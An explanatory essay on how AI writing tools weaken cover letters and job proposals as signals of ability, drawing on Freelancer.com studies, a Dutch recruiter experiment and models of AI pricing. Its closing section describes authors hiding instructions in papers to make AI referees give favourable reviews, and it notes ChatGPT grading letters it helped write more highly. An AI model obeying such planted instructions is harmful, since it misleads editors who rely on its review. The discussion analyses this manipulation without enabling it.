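In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post one-off tasks and workers around the world apply with a price and a short written proposal. Their data cover about 61,000 jobs and 2.7 million applications from January 2021 to July 2024. In April 2023, the site gave some paying members a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Employers couldn't see who had used it.

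To measure tailoring, the researchers had a language model grade each proposal 0, 1 or 2 on nine criteria. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details and understood the task's complexity, and four covered general matters like grammar and relevant experience. The job-specific grades counted double, but they dropped to zero if the worker had copied more than 96% of the proposal from another one. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

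Before ChatGPT, workers spent an average of only a minute and a half reading the advert and writing the proposal, but the same worker scored higher for tailoring after spending longer. Hired workers who had spent longer were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as a price cut of $25.67, on jobs with budgets of $30 to $250. Employers paid no detectable premium for the four general qualities.

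| What Galdin and Silbert observed | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 18 | 5.2 | 7.5 |
| Price cut worth as much as one standard deviation of score | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Change in the chance of a five-star completion for each extra point | +1.7 percentage points | about 0 |

Employers thus kept paying for tailoring, though less, after it had stopped predicting good work. The standard deviation of the scores rose from 3.0 to 4.6, so proposals hadn't all become alike. Proposals written with the site's tool averaged 11.9, and among these, the ones that had taken longer scored lower. A high score could now come from a careful worker or from one who had simply generated the proposal with the tool.

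These records don't measure ability directly, so they can't show whether abler workers lost jobs. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model like Spence's, in which abler workers find it easier to put effort into a proposal. They fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT, inferring workers' abilities from the prices they asked and the time they spent. Then they simulated the same market without written signals.

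In the simulation, employers hire workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fall by 5%. Employers are slightly better off, because lower wages more than make up for the weaker workers they hire. Abler workers lose out partly because they tend to have higher costs of doing the job, so they can't easily compete on price. They also get little help from reputation and other visible facts, which explain only about 3% of the estimated variation in ability.

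The simulation is an extreme case because it removes all the information in proposals, whereas the premium that employers actually paid fell by 42%. It also relies on the assumption that time spent on a proposal reveals ability. The 19% and 14% are estimates of what could happen if writing became useless as a signal, and nobody has observed such a change in who gets hired.

### The launch of a writing tool

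Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, looked more closely at the launch of the same tool on 19 April 2023. They used 5.8 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs from January to September of that year. They measured tailoring more simply, by counting the words a letter shared with the advert and giving more weight to unusual words.

Only workers on certain membership plans had the tool, so the researchers could compare changes among workers with and without access. But OpenAI had released GPT-4, a stronger model than the original ChatGPT, a month before the tool appeared, so the comparison depends on the assumption that GPT-4's effect had settled by then.

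Using the tool raised a letter's tailoring by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose earlier letters had been generic gained most, while a worker who had been one standard deviation above average gained less than half as much as the average worker. The tool therefore narrowed differences in writing skill, which weakens a signal in Spence's model.

Employers responded within a month. The link between tailoring and callbacks (private messages from the employer) weakened by 52%, and the link with job offers disappeared. The abstract of an earlier version, listed on EconPapers, gave the callback figure as 51%. The link with callbacks weakened by 70% for letters written with the tool and by 36% for the rest, though some of those other applicants may have used ChatGPT elsewhere. Still, anyone who kept writing careful letters by hand probably got less credit for them, because employers couldn't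 tell which letters those were.

Employers who had recently hired someone on the site discounted tailoring by about 51%, compared with 29% for other employers. Cui and colleagues suggest that these employers knew what applications used to look like and so noticed the change. They can't have learned much from disappointing hires, since few employers on the site hire repeatedly.

The benefit to the tool's users is less clear. Access raised the chance of a callback by an estimated 5.2%, but the result doesn't hold if the two groups' trends would have differed by a plausible amount without the tool. The earlier abstract said that access had raised callback rates, while the November 2026 revision calls the evidence suggestive.

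Workers submitted more than three-quarters of the AI drafts within a minute. When a worker spent about three minutes longer than usual on editing, the chance of getting the job was 0.29 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 0.44%. This doesn't prove that editing helps, because workers may take more care over jobs that suit them.

### Cover letters in front of recruiters

Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues (2026), in *Labor Market Signals*, ran an experiment with 137 Dutch university students who were looking for work. Each had an hour to write a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. A random half could use ChatGPT 3.5, the free version in spring 2024, after a short lesson on how to give it instructions. Two recruiters from that firm graded each letter without knowing about the experiment.

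ChatGPT improved the letters by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and the weakest letters improved most. Recruiters were no more likely to want to interview the students who had used it. The improvement was mostly in the opening and closing paragraphs, whereas recruiters' interest in an interview depended on clarity and on how well the student explained their motivation. Students asked ChatGPT for help with motivation, but recruiters graded that part no better. As for clarity, the tool cut the rate of language errors by 39% but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

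The sample was too small to rule out an effect on interviews. The 95% range for the odds of a better rating runs from about a quarter lower to more than double. Newer models might also write more convincingly about motivation. Zaccaria, one of the researchers, says in SUFE's *AI improves cover letters, but worsens matching in the labor market* that the results are probably conservative because the students used ChatGPT 3.5.

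In a second experiment, 401 recruiters from an online panel each graded five of the letters. One group knew that ChatGPT had helped with some of them and tried to identify which. They were right 49% of the time, no better than chance. Another group was told which letters had involved ChatGPT. They gave higher grades to the best unaided letters than the guessing group did, and were keener to interview those applicants, but they didn't mark down the assisted letters. Only two letters in the top third were unaided, so the size of this bonus is uncertain.

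### Why the results differ

Researchers in both markets found that AI helps weaker writers most. This seems to conflict with the wider spread of scores in Galdin and Silbert's data. A likely explanation is that the tool narrows the gap among people who use it but opens a new one between letters written with and without it.

The findings on callbacks and interviews differ partly because employers wanted different things. Employers on Freelancer.com had rewarded proposals that engaged with the details of the job. The tool could write such proposals, so its early users could have benefited before employers adjusted. The Dutch recruiters cared about qualities that ChatGPT 3.5 didn't improve, so the students had little to gain from using it.

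A more important disagreement concerns the harm to employers. Cui and colleagues found no change in wages or in the share of jobs that led to a hire and a finished project. They think employers partly made up for the loss by relying on work histories, as the link between a worker's reputation score and callbacks rose by 22%. But if Galdin and Silbert are right that reputation is a weak guide to ability, it is a poor substitute. Completion rates can't settle the question, because a mediocre programmer may finish a job that a better one would have done well.

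Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used a model to estimate the harm in the market for graduates, and put the loss at up to 0.8% compared with a world without language models. They assumed that the best workers normally go to the best firms, so every misleading letter can put someone in the wrong firm. None of the three teams compared the people hired with the people rejected, which would be the most direct evidence.

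### Software that scores applicants

Employers use AI too. In a survey by the Society for Human Resource Management, more than half of organisations used it for recruiting in 2025, according to Hospitality Net's *AI hiring is here. It’s making companies — and job seekers — miserable*. If software makes the first selection, applicants have to do well on whatever it measures.

Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?* (2026) describes tests of two recruitment platforms, Manatal and Talenteria, in January and February 2026. The campaign group created ten identical adverts for a technologist and ten imaginary candidates with identical CVs, then did the same for a legal officer. Identical CVs received different scores on both platforms, and on Talenteria the differences were large enough to determine whether a candidate was interviewed or rejected.

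The group also had ChatGPT write a CV from the wording of each advert. These CVs named no employers or universities, yet they scored higher than the human-written ones. The test covered only two kinds of job, and it doesn't show how much of the difference came from AI writing and how much from repeating the advert's words. The distinction hardly matters to an applicant, because a chatbot can do both in seconds.

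Randomness in a score can discourage gaming, as Braverman and Garg showed, but only if raising the score takes more effort than the better chance is worth. Generating a CV with AI takes almost no effort, so random scoring here adds mistakes without giving applicants much reason not to game the score.

Abbas Nejad and colleagues had ChatGPT grade the students' letters without telling it which ones it had helped to write, and it gave those letters higher grades. The human recruiters also graded them slightly higher overall, so the difference may not come entirely from ChatGPT's bias toward its own writing. But an employer who uses a chatbot to rank letters would reward applicants for using one, even for changes that don't make recruiters more interested in meeting them.

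Applicants also change how they behave in interviews. *Companies are screening job candidates with AI. Does it work?* (Melancon, 2026) describes a study by Akshat Lakhiwal and colleagues in which hundreds of job seekers recorded video answers to standard questions. Those who expected an AI system to judge them exaggerated more than those who expected a person. The AI system scored the exaggerators as highly as candidates who described the same qualifications honestly, but human evaluators generally gave the exaggerators lower ratings.

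By the narrow definition used earlier, inventing qualifications is fraud rather than gaming. Candidates defended it as necessary when they couldn't predict what the system would reward. When the researchers explained that the system analyzed facial expressions, tone and keywords to judge qualities such as teamwork, candidates exaggerated no more than they did for a human evaluator.

In Kenya, by contrast, disclosure led to more gaming, but phone users there saw an exact formula. The interviewees got only a general description, which may have reassured them without showing them how to gain points. After several interviews with the same system, they might learn to smile on cue and repeat the right words.

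### What employers can use instead

In *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, an article from Dartmouth's Tuck School of Business, Galdin suggests alternatives such as holding live conversations or tests, at least for better-paid jobs, and hiring someone for the first 10% of a project to see how it goes. A live test again requires more effort from weak candidates than from strong ones, while a trial contract lets the employer observe the work itself.

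Testing applicants takes time, and Galdin says that employers on Freelancer.com receive around 60 applications within a few minutes, so they need a quick way to choose whom to test. Work history is easy to check and harder to fake than a letter, but it favours people who have already had work. Freelancers who had never won a job on the site sent 13% of applications before ChatGPT and 21% afterwards. First-time job seekers and college applicants often have no comparable record.

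### When the toolmaker sets the price

An AI tool's effect on letters also depends on how its maker charges for it. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models an AI company that charges for a subscription and then for use. Employers see the letter but not how the applicant produced it. AI saves weaker applicants more effort, so they find a subscription worthwhile even for some less impressive letters that abler applicants would write without one.

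Suppose again that employers pay 1 to workers they think less able and 2 to those they think able. Without AI, each unit of letter quality costs a less able worker 1 and an able worker 0.5. An AI subscription costs 0.4 and lowers the cost per unit to 0.2 for a less able worker and 0.1 for an able one, counting usage charges and editing time. Each worker picks the cheaper method.

| Letter quality | Weaker applicant's cost | Abler applicant's cost | Difference |
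|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| 2.5 | 0.90 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

When letter quality is between 0.5 and 1, weaker applicants use the tool while abler ones still write by hand. Improving the letter therefore costs the abler applicant more, so a slightly better letter is no evidence of ability. In Vaccari's model, if everyone sends a letter of quality 0.5, employers will attribute a better letter to an able applicant only if the difference in cost between weaker and abler applicants is larger than it was at 0.5, which requires a quality above 2.5.

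If three-quarters of applicants are able, everyone can send a letter at level 0.5 and earn the average, 1.75. An able applicant keeps 1.5 after the cost of the letter. An able applicant who stood out would earn 2, but doing so would cost at least 0.65 and leave at most 1.35. Nobody therefore tries to stand out, and employers can't tell from the letters who is able.

If only half are able, the average is 1.5, and standing out becomes worthwhile. Able applicants then have to send a letter of quality 3, because the others could profitably copy anything less. This costs them 0.7, compared with 0.5 before the tool existed. Some of that is profit for the AI company, but Vaccari shows that the additional writing can use more resources than the tool saves, even when employers identify every applicant correctly.

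The company may profit from making imitation easier. If the tool gets better for weaker applicants, more able ones need better letters and buy more help. Competition between companies with the same technology would remove the subscription fee and bring the usage price down to the cost of computing. If the usage charge in the example already equals that cost, a letter of quality 5 would then sort the applicants and cost the able ones 0.5, the same as before AI. As with Spence's numbers, this works only if letters can get that good.

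Supervised work trials are a better signal in the model, because abler applicants have a larger cost advantage in them than in writing. If the trial is long enough, nobody needs to buy help with a letter. But lengthening a trial only somewhat can backfire if it leads the AI company to redesign its product for weaker applicants, so that letters stop revealing ability. Vaccari doesn't estimate any of these costs, so an employer can't use the model to decide how long a trial should be.

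### Hidden instructions for AI referees

*Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?* (Gans, 2025) considers how authors can manipulate an AI judge directly, by hiding instructions in their academic papers that tell it to give a favourable review. If AI reviews are cheap, human referees may stop reading papers, and if those reviews are also poor, the review system can collapse.

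In Gans's model, some cheating can help prevent this. When referees have a moderate chance of detecting hidden instructions, only authors of weak papers take the risk, so finding the instructions is good evidence that a paper is weak. Suppose 50 of 100 papers are weak, all 50 contain hidden instructions, and a check catches 25. Good papers then make up two-thirds of the remaining 75, instead of half. The risk of manipulation also gives referees a reason to read some papers themselves.

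Cheating no longer has a benefit once AI reviews are reasonably accurate. Referees can then safely rely on them, and Gans finds that strong detection is best. Cheating is useful when the reviews are poor, but only because researchers with good papers don't do it. Cover letters are different because both strong and weak applicants use ChatGPT, and recruiters can't tell who has.
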